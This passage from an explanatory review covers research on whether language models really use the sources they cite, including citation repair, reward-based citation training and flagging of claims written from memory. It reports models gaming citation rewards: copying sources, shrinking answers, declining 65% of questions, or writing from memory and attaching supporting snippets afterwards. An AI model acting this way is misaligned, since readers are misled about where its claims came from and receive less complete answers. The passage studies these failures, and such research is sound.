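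The finding about names also depends on the test. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so checking for "Uganda" was enough to tell whether a document was relevant. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. If the model cited that document too, that would be much stronger evidence that it relies on names and ignores content.

The researchers could also repair citations by strengthening or weakening the components they had found. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations on the simple questions and hardly affected the answers. Weakening a group of them by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, the share of answers that cited every necessary document and no others rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%. Some of the other answers failed only because the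 model wrote "from Document 1" instead of a marker. The components clearly affect whether the model cites at all, but adjusting them did little to help it choose the right set of documents.

### Training and selecting better citations

If removing a page reveals whether a model needs it, a developer could reward citations to pages that pass that test. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, do this with a version of Llama 3.1 that can cite single sentences in long documents. Their reward is high if the statement stays likely when the model sees only the cited text, and becomes unlikely when the cited text is missing:

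reward = log P(statement, cited text only) − log P(statement, everything except the cited text)

In the corn gluten example, when the model doesn't know the fact, the reward for citing A alone is log 0.88 − log 0.88, or zero. The reward for citing both pages is log 0.90 − log 0.20, or about 1.5. The method therefore handles duplicates by favoring citations to all of them. If the model already knows the fact, the reward for citing both is only 0.06, and the reward is nearly the same for good and bad citations.

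Chuang and colleagues had the model propose up to ten sets of citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised its F1 score, which combines citation precision and recall, from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model on the improved citations instead gave 77.9, and doing both gave 79.1. They had to correct for length to keep the model from simply citing more. Precision on one set of questions was 82% with the correction and 63% without it.

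The reward is meant to measure whether the model used the source, but GPT-4o scored the results on whether the source supports the statement, so the improvement is in support. Choosing among citations also leaves the statement unchanged, so if the model wrote it from memory, the method can only find a page that fits it better. Abbas and colleagues tested each half of the reward as a detector of claims written from memory. The two halves scored 0.59 and 0.67 on average, not far above guessing.

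Developers have trained deep research agents with rewards that don't measure whether the agent used the sources it cites. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a language model judges whether the cited snippets support each claim, and a second term in the reward checks that the cited identifiers exist. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar reward, with a weight of 0.6 on support and 0.4 on format. An agent that writes a whole report from memory and then finds a supporting snippet for every claim would get full marks under both rewards.

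Rewarding a model for supported sentences can also lead it to copy its sources and give less complete answers. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward equal to the share of its sentences that the source passages supported. That share rose from 87% to 99%, mostly because the model copied more, with the copied share of its text rising from 39% to 73%. Its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of expected answers it included fell from 46% to 28%. Penalising copying made the model decline to answer 65% of questions.

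Their remedy gives credit only to sentences that the model wrote in its own words, that say more than the question does, and that the passages support. It also rewards each sentence separately, so that a copied sentence can't benefit from a good one beside it. Across 20 combinations of models and question sets, the median result was a 38% lower error rate in the model's own sentences and 46% more supported ones. This improves support, but it may not make the model any more likely to use the sources it cites. The reward gives credit only to sentences in the model's own words, which could have come from memory, whereas a long copied passage almost certainly came from the page.

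Khan and Bhuyan propose, but haven't tried, a reward based on their probe that would penalise a model whenever its citation follows planted words. The reward would probably teach models to ignore stray phrases and choose better-supported pages, but a model could get the full reward while answering everything from memory.

A developer could instead leave the model alone and warn readers about suspicious citations. The best signal that Abbas and colleagues found is how much the passages change the model's prediction at the disputed number. If the prediction hardly changes, the model probably knew the number already. This scored 0.79 on average, but it fell to 0.65 among claims that the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters knew beforehand, which is where the warning matters most. At best, 45% of the flagged claims really came from memory. If missing such a claim is c times as harmful as a false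 alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of correct flags exceeds

1 / (1 + c)

If missing a claim and wrongly flagging one are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and no model reached it. If missing a claim is three times as harmful, the threshold falls to 25%. In that case, flagging reduced total harm by 32% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but by less than 8% for each of the others.

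### What this says about commercial assistants

None of these experiments tested whether a current commercial assistant used the sources it cited. Command R+ is a large model but dates from 2024, and most of the others are small open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In all the tests of source use, researchers chose the passages and put them in the prompt. Commercial assistants write their own search queries, open pages and may read far more text. Some may also add links in a separate step.

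The results show that a model can write fluent, well-formed citations to pages it didn't rely on, even when those pages support its claims. Larger models probably do this sometimes too, but their rates could be higher or lower than the ones in these results. Larger models know more, and among the Qwen models, the share of claims from memory rose with size. But the largest Qwen model was also much better at pointing out that its source disagreed with its memory, and a stronger model may choose pages more carefully. The subject also matters, because an assistant can't remember an event that happened after its training. It must have got the details from a page, though not necessarily the one it cites, or made them up.

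Outsiders can't run removal tests or activation patching on most commercial models, because the companies don't release the necessary probabilities or activations. Researchers could still change a fact on the page and see whether the answer changes, using the features that let developers supply their own documents, because this test requires only the text of the answer. Chuang and colleagues ran Anthropic's document citation feature, but they compared its citations with their own only on how well the cited text supported the answers.
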